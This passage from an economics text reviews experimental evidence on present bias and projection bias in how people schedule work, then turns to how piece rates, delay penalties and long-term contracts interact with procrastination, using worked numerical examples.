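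These participants seem to have understood their own bias much better than Augenblick and Rabin's did. They predicted that they would assign about three more strings to later days, and they actually assigned about four more. Their estimated β̂ for effort was 0.80–0.88, so they recognised around 60% of their bias. But the gap between β and β̂ is not statistically significant, so they may have been fully sophisticated. In the estimates that treat money and effort separately, Cerrone and colleagues can't rule out complete naivety either.

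One possible reason people look more self-aware in the three-day experiment is that, as Cerrone and colleagues point out, tomorrow's choices are easier to predict than next week's. The researchers also suspect that Fedyk's participants tended to repeat themselves, because they predicted their future choices directly after stating how much future work they wanted. In the three-day experiment, people did their tasks between those two steps. They also showed little bias about money, so they had less to get wrong.

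Dropping the assumption that money and effort work alike is a less likely reason why these participants seem more self-aware than earlier ones. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed the assumption on their own data, they estimated β at 0.71 and β̂ at 0.74, which made the participants look almost fully sophisticated. So at least in this experiment, the assumption exaggerated self-awareness, and dropping it can't explain the difference.

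Participants may also not have made their predictions very carefully. A participant earned 20p if a randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of his actual choice. Choices for today and for later differed by only about half a job on average, so a participant who ignored his bias completely would usually still have earned the 20p.

People may find the bias easier to see in others. According to Cerrone and colleagues, Fedyk estimated her participants' actual β at 0.82–0.86. They believed that other people's β was 0.87, close to the truth, but their predictions about themselves implied a β̂ of 1.03–1.05, meaning that they didn't expect to put off work themselves.

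| Experiment | β for effort | Believed β̂ for effort | β for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | not measured | 0.97–0.99 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | same as effort, by assumption |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 | same as effort, by assumption |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.93–1.09 |

The experiments also differ in how β for effort relates to β for money. The two were unrelated among the Berkeley students but strongly correlated, at 0.77, in the three-day experiment. Part of that correlation is probably an artefact, because both estimates use the same-day choices from days 1 and 2. A participant who happened to choose a lot of work in those choices would get a higher β for both.

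### How large is the bias on average?

Imai, Rutter and Camerer combined 28 studies in which people divided money or work between dates, as the Berkeley students did. On average, they found no present bias for money. For effort, the uncorrected average β was about 0.88. But the less precise studies tended to report lower values of β, which suggests that researchers published striking results more readily. Reddinger (2025) reports in *Temptation* that various corrections for this put the average between 0.90 and 0.99.

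A β of 0.83 may therefore be too low for a typical person. In the earlier example where the agent chooses e = β, a β of 0.95 would reduce his effort by 5% instead of 17%, and he would lose only 0.25% of his surplus. If he is naive, though, he could still lose a lot by repeatedly delaying.

### When people prefer to get it over with

All the experiments above asked people how much work to do. The naive agent who never starts instead chooses whether to do the whole task today or leave all of it until later. An experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested this kind of choice with the same Greek transcription task that Augenblick and colleagues used.

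The students had four days to complete one block of chores, for which they received 25 Canadian dollars at the end of the week. They saw a range of schedules, such as 16 chores today, 20 tomorrow or 25 the day after, and answered "today" or "not today" for each. Only one schedule counted, and the computer had picked it at random. Like a procrastinator, a student who answered "not today" could not control what they would decide tomorrow.

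Most of the students wanted to start immediately. The 52 students with complete data chose the earlier of two days 78% of the time. They chose it 52% of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Some students gave up about six minutes to finish sooner. The β-δ model fits these choices only if β is about 1.54, which would mean that the students cared more about tomorrow's discomfort than today's.

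The researchers designed the experiment to detect naive procrastinators. Such a person would rather do the task today than in two days, but if he could also do it tomorrow, he would put it off today and again tomorrow, and end up doing it in two days. This happened in about 1% of the sets of choices the researchers could classify. In about 9%, students seemed to foresee their own delay and acted early to prevent it. Of the 82 students who finished, 50 were time-consistent throughout.

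It's not obvious how to reconcile this with the Berkeley results. Every student had to log in and do a chore each day anyway, so finishing early didn't save them that trouble. A wish to avoid more decisions doesn't easily explain the results, because students were just as keen to finish early on Tuesday, when fewer decisions remained, as on Monday. Dread doesn't easily explain them either. The researchers found that a standard model of dread would also make people do more work early when they can divide it, and the Berkeley students did the opposite.

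The researchers think the most plausible explanation is an urge to get things started. Someone who can divide a job satisfies this urge by doing a few tasks today and leaving the rest, but someone who must do all or nothing has to complete the whole job to satisfy it. This would make both sets of results possible, but the researchers call the explanation somewhat unsatisfying, and nobody has yet tested it with these tasks.

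This result is awkward for the theory, because its most dramatic prediction, endless delay, is about this kind of task. But the conditions favoured promptness, since the students had only about 25 minutes of chores, a reminder every morning and a screen already open in front of them. Akerlof needed a day to send his box, and nothing made him sit down to it. An urge to get started might be enough to make someone do the chores promptly but not enough to make them send the box.

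### When the choice is sure to count

In nearly all of these experiments, each choice had only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger suspected that this weakens present bias, because an option is most tempting when it is both immediate and certain. Some older results with imaginary money support this. When Keren and Roelofsma offered $50 now or $55 in four weeks, 82% of people chose the $50, but only 37% did when both dates were 26 weeks later. When each prize had only a 50% chance of being paid, 39% chose the $50 with the earlier dates and 33% with the later ones, so most of the present bias was gone.

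Reddinger tested the idea with real work. About 200 online workers divided a job of counting zeros in strings of digits between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. Reddinger varied how likely a worker's choice on that Wednesday was to count:

| Chance that the Wednesday choice counts | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 |
| 20% | 0.775 |
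| 50% | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.281 |

With a 10% chance, the result is close to the Berkeley students'. With certainty, many more people left nearly all the work to the second week than had planned to on Monday. Postponing also reduced the total at the exchange rate Reddinger used for this comparison, from 360 tasks to 288 for someone who put off everything. That was a good reason to postpone, but it applied equally on Monday and Wednesday.

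The 0.281 figure is only a rough estimate, because its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.65 and it relies on a single exchange rate and on a cost curve measured in the 10% group. The evidence that certain and uncertain choices differ is much stronger than the evidence for how much they differ. If the difference holds up, the usual estimates understate the bias in ordinary life, where a person's decision not to work this afternoon is certain to take effect. That would at least partly offset the correction for selective publication.

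### Did they have a good reason to change their minds?

Suppose a student plans to do 25 tasks next Wednesday but does only 21 when the day comes. He may be present-biased, or he may have slept badly. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that such accidents need not cancel out over many people, so the average person may cut back even if there is no bias.

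One of their examples concerns a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth did so on the day. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that he prefers the healthy one by 5. If he doesn't know in advance how he will feel, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so he orders the healthy one as a precaution. Most people in this position will later want to switch. If 38% of the group are uncertain and the rest already know how they will feel, half can choose the healthy snack in advance and a fifth on the day, as in the experiment, without anyone having inconsistent preferences.

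The same thing can happen with work. Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to do half of a job on the first day but, when that day comes, do 45% of it on average, roughly as the Berkeley students did. They assume that the cost of effort is quadratic and known. If people learn how unpleasant each day will be only when the first day arrives, and the two days are unrelated, β is 0.82. Under other assumptions about what people learn and when, which Strack and Taubinsky consider just as plausible, the same figures give a β of 0.56 or 1.53.

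Strack and Taubinsky also prove a result about options on a single scale, such as the share of work to do first, where a person likes each option less the further it is from his favourite. His changes of plan can rule out time consistency only if he ranks two of the options one way in advance and the other way every time the day comes. If he plans to do half the work first, for example, he would have to do less than half every time. They know of no experiment with such extreme results. For the Berkeley data, they calculate that β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they discard the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

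Augenblick and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In their simulations, uncertainty generally made β look too high, which would hide present bias rather than create it. They also argued that a person who expects to learn something useful should want flexibility, yet the students who changed their plans most were the ones who chose commitment. Strack and Taubinsky reply that the simulations covered only surprises that affect both working days alike. A surprise that affects one day more than the other can bias β in either direction. They also calculate that the data on commitment hardly narrow the range.

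The objection is weaker against Reddinger's comparison. Workers were assigned at random to make certain choices, so bad nights and unexpected visitors should have been equally common in every group. Such surprises could distort each estimate of β, but they wouldn't explain why the estimates differ so much.

A better method is to ask people how much money, paid later, they would want for doing the work. Suppose someone asks £10, a week ahead, for an hour of typing. On the day, he is equally likely to feel well and ask £8 or feel unwell and ask £16, so he asks £12 on average. A time-consistent person who knew these odds would also have asked £12 a week ahead, so ordinary good and bad days can't explain the difference. If present bias explains it, β is 10/12, or 0.83.

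This works because money that arrives later is a stable measure. A bad night makes typing more unpleasant today, but it doesn't change what £10 will be worth to him next month. Strack and Taubinsky consider this assumption reasonable for the experiments by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk, in which people chose how much to work at different wages and were paid later. Cerrone and colleagues also rely on it. The experiments in which people only divided work between two dates, including the one at Berkeley, have no such measure.

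The calculation assumes that people know how likely they are to feel well. Suppose another person has no present bias but wrongly expects to feel well every time. He asks £8 in advance and an average of £12 on the day, and a researcher who trusted his forecast would conclude that his β is 0.67. Augenblick and Rabin's participants had seven weeks to find out what the work was like, so they were less likely to make this mistake. But they still wanted fewer tasks just after finishing some than just before starting.

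## Do people misjudge how unpleasant effort will be?

People with projection bias judge future work by how they feel now, as Augenblick and Rabin's tired participants did, so they misjudge the effort cost itself. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave a formula for this bias in 2003. In *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021), Kaufmann works out how it affects someone who gets more tired the longer she works.

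### Plans that shrink during the day

Write c′(e) for the marginal cost after e hours of work, or how unpleasant it is to carry on at that point. Someone who has worked s hours so far predicts that the marginal cost after e hours will be

(1 − α)c′(e) + αc′(s)

Her prediction is a weighted average of how she will feel then and how she feels now. The weight on her current feeling, α, measures the bias and lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 she predicts correctly, and with α = 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now. She values the reward correctly, because money is worth about as much to a tired person as to a rested one.

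Kaufmann's example is Anna, who has an exam tomorrow and an α of 0.5. Each hour of study has a benefit of 3, and the marginal cost after e hours is e. Anna isn't tired before she starts, so she predicts a marginal cost of only e/2. That reaches 3 after six hours, so she plans to study for six. After two hours, she predicts (e + 2)/2 and plans four hours in total. After three hours, her actual marginal cost reaches 3, and she stops.

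Anna has done half of what she planned, but three hours is the right amount. To decide whether to continue for a few more minutes, she only needs to know how unpleasant studying is now, which she does. Kaufmann proves that someone like Anna always stops at the right time if the work gets steadily more unpleasant and each extra hour brings no more benefit than the last.

A naive present-biased student with β = 0.83 would also fall short of her plan. She would plan three hours, stop after about two and a half, and be better off if somebody held her to the plan. But holding Anna to her six hours would eliminate her net gain from studying, because six hours bring a benefit of 18 at a cost of 18, whereas three hours bring 9 at a cost of 4.5. So someone who does less than she planned hasn't necessarily worked too little.

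Wrong forecasts about future effort do harm when another decision depends on them. Kaufmann describes a student who has two equally valuable problem sets to do on the same day, first economics and then mathematics. She stops work on the economics after five hours because she expects to spend five on the mathematics too, but she is tired by then and gives up after three. If she had foreseen this, she would have switched sooner.

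Projection bias can also make people postpone work. Suppose a student has three days for an assignment that would take 18 hours at today's speed, and lectures and office hours will make her 50% faster each day. She should work about 2.2 hours today, 3.2 tomorrow and 4.9 on the last day. With an α of 0.5, she instead works 1.5, 2.7 and 5.5 hours. Leaving an hour's work until tomorrow saves her twenty minutes. The more tired she is when she decides, the more those twenty minutes seem worth, so she leaves too much for later.

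### Starting and giving up

Some tasks, such as applying to college or earning a qualification, benefit the agent only if she finishes them. To judge whether an hour's work is worthwhile, she therefore has to predict how unpleasant the rest will be.

In a version of another of Kaufmann's examples, Alice needs six hours to finish an application that is due tonight. She has the same α and the same costs as Anna, so the application will really cost her 18. Before she starts, she thinks it will cost 9. After s hours, she thinks that the remaining work will cost 9 + 3s − 0.75s². This rises to 12 after two hours, even though she has less left to do, and then falls. What she does depends on the reward:

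| Reward for finishing | What Alice does | Is it worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Never starts | No |
| 9 to 12 | Starts and gives up | No |
| 12 to 18 | Finishes | No |
| Above 18 | Finishes | Yes |

With a reward of 11, Alice gives up after about fifty minutes, having lost about 0.4. If she had committed to finishing, she would have lost 7. Commitment helps a naive procrastinator, but it would hurt Alice because she would commit while still underestimating the work.

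The losses can be much larger when the work takes many days, because a person is rested again every morning and again underestimates how unpleasant the work will be. Suppose a student needs to study an average of five hours a day for 100 days to get an A. The total unpleasantness of that work is 1,250, on a scale where the A is worth 1,000 to her. On the first morning she expects it to be only 625, so she starts. After an hour and a half the project no longer seems worthwhile, and she decides to drop it. The next morning she starts again. Because she does less than five hours a day, the hours she needs on each remaining day keep growing. About halfway through, she would need nine hours a day, which looks like too much even when she is rested, so she gives up for good after a little over fifty hours of wasted study.

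If the A is worth 1,200 instead, she keeps going for about eighty days and wastes around 190 hours. So a principal who raises a prize by too little can make the agent worse off and still not get the result. Kaufmann shows that even someone with a very slight bias can do nearly all the work and then fail to finish, though only for a narrow range of rewards.

### How wrong are people about being tired?

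Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, measured these errors with 1,566 online workers. The workers counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds. Fresh workers, who had done five grids, were willing to do an average of 21.3 more for $2. Tired workers, who had done twenty, were willing to do an average of 20.4 more, but for $3.

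After completing five grids, another 298 people predicted how many more they would be willing to do for $3 once they had done twenty. They predicted 22.1 on average but were then willing to do only 17.0, so their predictions were 30% too high. Nearly a third overestimated by more than five grids and so missed a bonus for accuracy.

Some of this error may come from inexperience rather than projection bias. People who had done five grids didn't yet know what twenty were like, and they might have thought the job would stay bearable. The bonus may have made the measured error smaller, since it gave people a reason to stick to their predictions.

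To separate projection from inexperience, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked another 666 people to do twenty grids and to guess how much other people were willing to do. Each guess within five grids of the true average earned 50 cents. People guessed accurately about workers who were as tired as they were. In their first guesses, fresh people overestimated what tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired people underestimated what fresh workers would do by about 21%. The tired people had been fresh only about twenty minutes earlier, so inexperience doesn't easily explain their error. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch therefore attribute roughly half of the 50% error to projection and the rest to inexperience.

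Their best evidence comes from people who guessed twice about the same fresh workers. They were right on average the first time, when they were fresh too. After fifteen more grids, they lowered their guess by 19%, and about a quarter fewer of them were close enough to earn the bonus. This helps answer Breig and colleagues' objection to Augenblick and Rabin's result, which is that participants who wanted less future work after finishing some tasks might have learned that the tasks were worse than they had thought. In this experiment, learning how bad the twentieth grid is would tell people nothing new about how someone feels after the fifth.

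Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also collect other estimates of α. Augenblick and Rabin put it between 0.27 and 0.53, and a study of mail-order sales of winter clothing put it between 0.31 and 0.50. Anna's 0.5 is near the top of both ranges. With an α of 0.3, she would plan 4.3 hours of study instead of six but still stop after three.

Projection bias therefore makes people overestimate how unpleasant effort will be only if they make their plans when tired. If they plan when rested, they underestimate it. An employer who asks for volunteers on Monday morning will get more promises than one who asks on Friday afternoon, but may not get more work. A rested manager is likely to make the same mistake about a tired team and expect too much of it.

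### Expecting to have more time

An agent can know exactly how unpleasant a task is and still be wrong about what else he will have to do that day. In Breig and colleagues' model, the cost of an evening's effort is the square of the number of tasks the agent does, counting other demands on his time as tasks. Suppose he must divide ten tasks between Monday and Wednesday evenings and expects both evenings to be otherwise free. He plans five for each. If other work equal to two tasks turns up on Monday, he does four of the ten that evening and leaves six for Wednesday, so that his total load is the same on both days.

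A present-biased agent with β = 2/3 and no other work would also plan five tasks for each day, then do four on the first and six on the second. A reminder like the one in Breig and colleagues' experiment would distinguish this agent from the optimist. If the optimist learned from it to expect a busy Monday, he would plan four tasks for that day and do four, while the present-biased agent would still plan five and do four.

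The study's classification attributed more of the changed plans to mistaken beliefs than to present bias, but this doesn't show that students are generally too optimistic. In the first week, about 15% of the students put tasks off and another 15% moved tasks earlier, so on average students put off almost nothing.

The students were more consistently wrong about their bedtimes, going to bed an average of 35 to 40 minutes later than they had planned. Present bias could explain this too, since staying up is pleasant now and the tiredness comes tomorrow. But students who received the reminder predicted their bedtimes more accurately the following week, so at least part of the error came from a mistaken belief, which they were able to correct.

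Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They thought people neglect what they know about how such tasks usually turn out. Breig and colleagues cite a review that found the same optimism in tasks as different as filling in tax forms and queueing for petrol. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found in 1994 that students finished their theses later than they had expected, and attributed the delay to students underestimating how many hours a thesis takes. Kaufmann suggests that students may also overestimate how many hours they will work each day, as Anna does.

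Both errors make a project look easier than it is. Someone who expects a report to take seven hours when it takes ten has underestimated the cost of effort, even if he knows exactly how unpleasant each hour will be. Present bias is equivalent to the opposite error, overestimating that cost, which leads people to take on too little. People with the planning fallacy take on too much and finish late.

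### Is exercise more pleasant than people expect?

The best evidence that people overestimate the unpleasantness of effort concerns exercise and other healthy habits. In *Foreseeing Versus Feeling*, Yang, Sheeran and Conner asked 857 people how pleasant and enjoyable it would be to do each of eight things, including exercising, flossing and eating vegetables, every day for three months. Three months later they asked how it had been. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average forecast was 3.26 and the average reported experience was 3.50. Forecasts were too low in 43% of cases, too high in 31% and exactly right in 26%.

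The average error is only about a quarter of a point, and it may not measure a mistake about effort. People were recalling three months at once. About three in ten never answered the second survey, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, though they got similar results from the people who answered both surveys. The forecasts were about daily habits, so someone who exercised only twice a week may have been rating an easier routine than the one they had imagined. Half of the eight habits also involved avoiding something, such as snacks or alcohol, which takes restraint but not much work.

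Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found exercise to be less unpleasant than people expect. They suggest that people remember the discomfort of past exercise more easily than the pleasure. Projection bias might also contribute. If the first ten minutes of a run are the worst, someone who assumes the rest will feel the same will overestimate how unpleasant the run will be. In the counting job, the first grids were the easiest, so the same bias made people too optimistic.

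Experience seems to correct some of these errors. In *Examining the role of route familiarity*, Öz, de Geus and colleagues had 47 people run the same 3.5-kilometre forest trail four times, rating their expected exertion before each run and their actual exertion after it. The gap between the two shrank after the first run and then stayed about the same. People also enjoyed a run more when it was easier than they had expected. Most of the runners were already very active, though, and people who avoid exercise might have more to learn.

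It isn't clear that correcting a gloomy forecast makes people do more. In Yang and colleagues' data, people with accurate forecasts kept up their habits better than people who were wrong in either direction. Those who expected to enjoy a habit did more of it if they were right, but slightly less if they were badly wrong. The researchers didn't change anyone's expectations, so these differences may have other causes. Still, a coach who promises beginners that they will love running could disappoint them.

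People can also underestimate how unpleasant mental work will be, as the counting experiment showed. In an experiment that Newswise described, people earned 5 or 10 cents for each section they evaluated of either a computer manual or a joke book. Another group only predicted how long they would continue, and they expected the pay to matter most. Among the people who did the reading, only enjoyment affected how long they continued. Fradera (2015) concludes in *Our shifting motivations* that people looking ahead to a task think about its tangible benefits and underestimate how much the experience itself will matter. They would therefore expect to last longer with the manual than they really would, and might also fail to foresee how much they would enjoy a run.

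The evidence that people overestimate effort is much weaker than the evidence for present bias. It consists mostly of people's ratings of exercise and healthy habits, and a quarter of a point on a rating scale can't be converted into a percentage of c(e). The evidence for present bias comes from many experiments in which people chose how much real work to do, although the average size of the bias is uncertain and may be small. The evidence that rested people underestimate tedious work is also better than the evidence for overestimation, because Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch assigned people to groups at random and paid them for accuracy. Their participants' 30% error is larger than the 9–14% by which people in the main experiments on present bias cut immediate work, though inexperience probably caused part of the error.

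When an agent in a model overestimates the cost of effort by a factor of 1/β, it's usually safer to treat this as another way of writing present bias than as a description of what people believe. Someone who has never exercised may really overestimate how unpleasant it is, and a trial session might be enough to correct him. But an employee who keeps putting off a dull report may already know how dull it is, or may even underestimate how long it will take. Telling him that it won't be as bad as he fears is unlikely to get him to write it.

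## How should someone who procrastinates be paid?

An employer can make up for a worker's present bias by paying a higher piece rate, but how much this costs the employer depends on what the worker believes when he signs the contract.

### A worked piece-rate contract

Suppose output equals effort, each unit of output is worth 1 to the principal, and effort e costs the agent e²/2. The efficient amount of work is 1. Well before the work starts, the principal offers a piece rate of r per unit plus a fixed sum, which can be negative. An agent who signs does the work and is paid some time later, while one who refuses gets 0. The principal knows what kind of agent she faces and picks the contract that earns her the most.

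On the day, a present-biased agent with β = 0.83 maximises 0.83re − e²/2, so he produces 0.83r. The fixed sum doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same however much he produces.

A sophisticated agent foresees this. At a rate of 1/0.83, or 1.20, he produces 1 unit. The high rate costs the principal nothing, because she can recover the extra pay by lowering the fixed sum. The agent signs well in advance, so he accepts any contract whose total pay covers his cost of effort, e²/2. The principal keeps e − e²/2, which is largest at e = 1. She pays 1.20 for the unit and deducts 0.70, so he receives 0.50, which equals his cost of effort.

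A naive agent expects to produce r, because he thinks he will weigh pay and work equally on the day. He would then earn r² for work that costs him r²/2, so he accepts a deduction of up to r²/2. But he will really produce 0.83r, which makes the principal's profit

0.83r − 0.83r² + r²/2

This is largest at r = 0.83/0.66, or 1.26. The agent accepts a deduction of 0.79 because he expects to produce 1.26 units, but he produces only 1.04. He receives 0.522 for work that costs him 0.545, so he is 0.023 worse off than if he had refused. The principal sets the rate above 1.20 because a higher rate also increases how much he overestimates his earnings, and she can deduct the overestimate.

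Being slightly aware that he will procrastinate barely helps him. If he believes his future β is 0.96, roughly what Augenblick and Rabin's estimates suggest, he still loses 0.021.

The third agent has no present bias but a lasting misbelief about cost. He thinks effort costs e²/1.66, both when he signs and when he works. At a rate of r he also produces 0.83r, so a rate of 1.20 would get one unit from him. But he won't sign unless his pay covers the cost he imagines, and no deduction can recover the difference between that and the real cost. The principal keeps e − e²/1.66, which is largest at e = 0.83, with a rate of 1. She then pays him 0.415 in total for work that really costs him 0.344.

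| Agent | Piece rate | Deduction | Work he expects to do | Work he does | His gain or loss | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Naive | 1.26 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.04 | −0.023 | 0.522 |
| Cost misbelief | 1 | 0.415 | 0.83 | 0.83 | +0.071 | 0.415 |

All three biased agents respond to a piece rate in the same way, but only the agent with the cost misbelief works too little. The present-biased agents judge the cost of the work correctly when they sign, and the principal can use the contract to get the effort they agreed to. If a present-biased agent instead signs on the morning of the work, he demands as much as the agent with the cost misbelief. The principal then offers him the same rate of 1, and he produces the same 0.83.

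The large deductions are the least realistic part of this example. Few employers can charge someone 0.70 for a job that pays 1.20. If the principal can't make deductions, the best simple piece rate is 0.50 for every agent in the table. The unbiased agent then produces 0.50 and the others 0.415. The principal can do better by setting a target, paying a present-biased agent 0.415 for 0.83 units and nothing for less. On the day, he values this pay at 0.83 × 0.415 = 0.344, which just covers the cost of the work. He therefore produces twice as much as under the piece rate, but still not the efficient amount.

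On longer jobs, the timing of the work also matters. In *Time-inconsistent contract theory* (2023), an agent works continuously and the principal pays him at the end. If he discounts exponentially, the best contract pays a constant rate on his final output. With other kinds of discounting, the rate generally depends on when he produced the output. Even under the best contract, a sophisticated agent with a stronger bias postpones some of his effort.

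### Penalties for delay

A piece rate influences how much the agent does. For a single task, such as a report, the principal may care more about when the agent does it. In the earlier delay example, a large enough daily penalty stopped a naive agent from procrastinating on a task that cost the same every day. In *Incentives for Procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), the cost varies randomly from day to day, so a good incentive has to stop the agent from procrastinating but still let him wait when he should.

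Suppose the task has an effort cost of 9 on a good day and 12 on a bad one. Each day is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent learns which it is that morning. Every day of delay costs the principal 1. The agent should do the task at once if the day is good but wait if it is bad, because the next good day is two days away on average, so the expected cost of waiting is 9 + 2 = 11, which is less than 12.

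An agent with no bias does this if he pays a penalty of 1 for each day's delay. But under the same penalty, a naive agent with β = 0.8 waits on every good day, because he compares a cost of 9 for working now with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 for waiting.

The principal can correct this by charging more than the delay costs her. With a daily penalty of p, the naive agent expects waiting to cost 9 + 2p in total, and he works on a good day if

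0.8(9 + 2p) ≥ 9

which requires a penalty of at least 1.125. The penalty can also be too harsh. Once p is above 1.5, he expects to do the task tomorrow whatever kind of day it is, at an average cost of 10.5. He will then do it even on a bad day if 0.8(p + 10.5) is at least 12, which happens from p = 4.5. Any penalty from 1.125 up to 4.5 therefore makes him work on good days and wait on bad ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a principal who knows the distribution of costs can always reach this first-best outcome, in which the total cost of work and delay is as low as possible.

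When only the agent knows the distribution of his task's costs, a penalty equal to the true cost of delay still makes unbiased agents weigh delay correctly, whatever their tasks. With procrastinators, the right penalty depends on the task. Suppose one agent in twenty has a task that costs 20 every day. By the rule for constant costs, he needs a penalty of at least 5, but that penalty makes the other nineteen work on bad days. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the principal often can't reach the first best with procrastinators in this situation, and that the best she can do typically involves a punishment for delay that increases over time.

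In the example, she could charge 2 a day at first and 6 a day later. While the penalty is 2, the agents with the variable task behave efficiently, and half of those remaining finish each day. The agent with the constant task waits until the penalty rises to 6, and would never finish if it stayed at 2. The best time to raise it is after three days, when only an eighth of the agents with the variable task still have it to do, so the higher penalty pushes few of them into working on a bad day. The average loss relative to the first best is then 0.21 per agent, compared with 0.475 if she charges 6 from the start.

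A principal who collects the penalties may not want the agent to finish at all. For example, a penalty of 1.1 a day is slightly too small to make the agent with the variable task work on a good day, because 0.8 × (9 + 2.2) = 8.96, which is less than 9. He signs expecting about one day's delay, then pays 1.1 every day. She loses only 1 a day, so she profits from his procrastination, although raising the penalty by 0.025 would end it. A sophisticated agent would foresee the delay and ask for enough pay to cover it.

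### A late start without any bias

A good scheme may even lead an unbiased agent to start late. In *Dynamic Reward Design*, Liu (2026) considers a firm that wants a worker to come to the office. The worker's cost of coming in is random each day, and only he knows it. He has no present bias. The firm can reward him but can't fine him or take a deposit.

Suppose the worker's cost of coming in each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and his attendance is worth 1.2 a day to the firm. If there is only one day, the firm's best wage is 0.60, and he comes in 60% of the time. If there is a second day, the firm can hold back the 0.60 he earned on the first and pay it only if he comes in again, along with another 0.50 for the second day, which is only his average cost. He would lose 1.10 by staying home on the second day, and coming in never costs him more than 1, so he is certain to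 come.

Liu calculates the best payment scheme for three days when coming in costs the worker between $1 and $2 a day and is worth $2 a day to the firm. The worker receives $4.82 for coming in on all three days, $2.76 for only the last two, $1.14 for only the last, and nothing for any other pattern. The firm earns an average of $1.01 over the three days, compared with $0.75 if it offers the best one-day wage of $1.50 every day.

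Under these payments, a worker has about a 78% chance of starting on the first day, an 8% chance of starting later and a 14% chance of never coming in. Liu finds that under some conditions the best scheme makes a worker put off starting for many periods and then work without a break until the end. If the firm could take a deposit, the worker would start at once. The worker is responding sensibly to what the firm offers, even though the late start and unbroken run of work look much like a student's last-minute effort.

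Present bias would interfere with this scheme mainly at the beginning. A naive worker with β = 0.83, paid after the last day, would have only a 48% chance of starting on the first day. But once he had started, he would always finish, because quitting would forfeit too much held-back pay. A completion bonus can therefore keep a procrastinator working, but the employer needs something else to get him started.

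### The career that starts next year

Liu's worker eventually collects the pay that the firm holds back, but a naive present-biased worker may accept low pay now in return for a reward that he will never collect.

*Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents Are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) models a firm that employs the same worker indefinitely. The firm can check his effort and pay him in the same period, so his pay counts as immediate and present bias needn't reduce his effort. The firm offers a sophisticated worker the same contract as an unbiased one, but it lets a naive worker choose between an ordinary job and one that promises an attractive career after a hard or badly paid probation. The naive worker always plans to take the second option next period.

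*When Protection Becomes Exploitation* (Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to a job with three periods. For example, suppose the worker does one unit of work each year, which costs him 0.50 and is worth 1 to the firm. He has β = 0.83 and could earn nothing elsewhere, so an ordinary contract pays him 0.50 a year.

For the second year, the firm promises him a choice. He can stay in the ordinary job at 0.50 a year or join a training programme that pays only 0.085 that year but leads to a wage of 1 in the third. Compared with the ordinary job, the programme pays 0.415 less in the second year and 0.50 more in the third, so from the first year it looks better by 0.085. Multiplied by β, that gain is worth 0.07 to him today, so he accepts a first-year wage of 0.43 instead of 0.50.

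When the second year arrives, the loss of 0.415 is immediate and the later gain is worth only 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.415. The programme is no longer better than the ordinary job, so he turns it down if the firm makes it very slightly less attractive. He has then given up 0.07 of his wage for a career he never pursues, even though the firm kept all its promises.

The firm can't credibly promise him more than 1 for the third year, because he would expect it to dismiss him instead of paying. Englmaier and colleagues point out that laws that make dismissal expensive remove this limit. If dismissing him costs the firm 0.50, it can credibly promise 1.50, and the best version of the trick then reduces his first-year wage to 0.36. A law meant to protect him therefore lowers his early pay by making the false hope more believable, and it doesn't change his later pay.

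A minimum wage doesn't help him either. If the firm has to pay him 0.50 in the first year, it can ask for about 7% more work, which leaves him as badly off as before. He then works harder than an unbiased worker would, which is the opposite of what one expects from a procrastinator.

Some evidence fits the result about dismissal costs. Englmaier and colleagues cite Leonardi and Pica, who found that an Italian reform that made dismissal more expensive slightly reduced wages, mostly for young workers in new jobs. Another study found that wages rose in Spain when dismissal became cheaper. But workers may accept lower starting pay in return for more security. Englmaier and colleagues reply that such workers should expect a stronger bargaining position and higher pay later, but the Italian reform didn't raise the wages of established workers. None of this evidence measures present bias, so it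 can't show that firms were exploiting it.

The example also needs a whole year of training to count as "now", whereas most evidence for present bias concerns work on the same day. When the worker decides whether to join the programme, nearly all of the hard year is still in the future. The bias might still stop him from applying this afternoon, but the firm would have to make the application very unpleasant to keep him out for good.

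In the 2017 model, a worker who is only partly aware of his bias gets the same contract as a fully naive one, so learning about his bias helps him only if he learns its full extent. This is because his real β determines whether he takes up the career when the time comes, and the firm knows his real β. Naivety doesn't always hurt workers, though. Fahn and Seibel (2019), in *Inconsistent time preferences and on-the-job search*, find that when firms can't offer long-term contracts, naive workers who can look for other jobs end up better off than sophisticated or unbiased ones, and also search more.

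### A year of data entry

All these contracts depend on how workers respond to pay. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, tested this in a 13-month experiment with a data-entry firm in Mysore, India. The main results cover 102 workers over eight months. The workers typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each correct field, plus 15 rupees for turning up. With absences counted as zero, they entered about 5,300 fields and earned 173 rupees a day on average.

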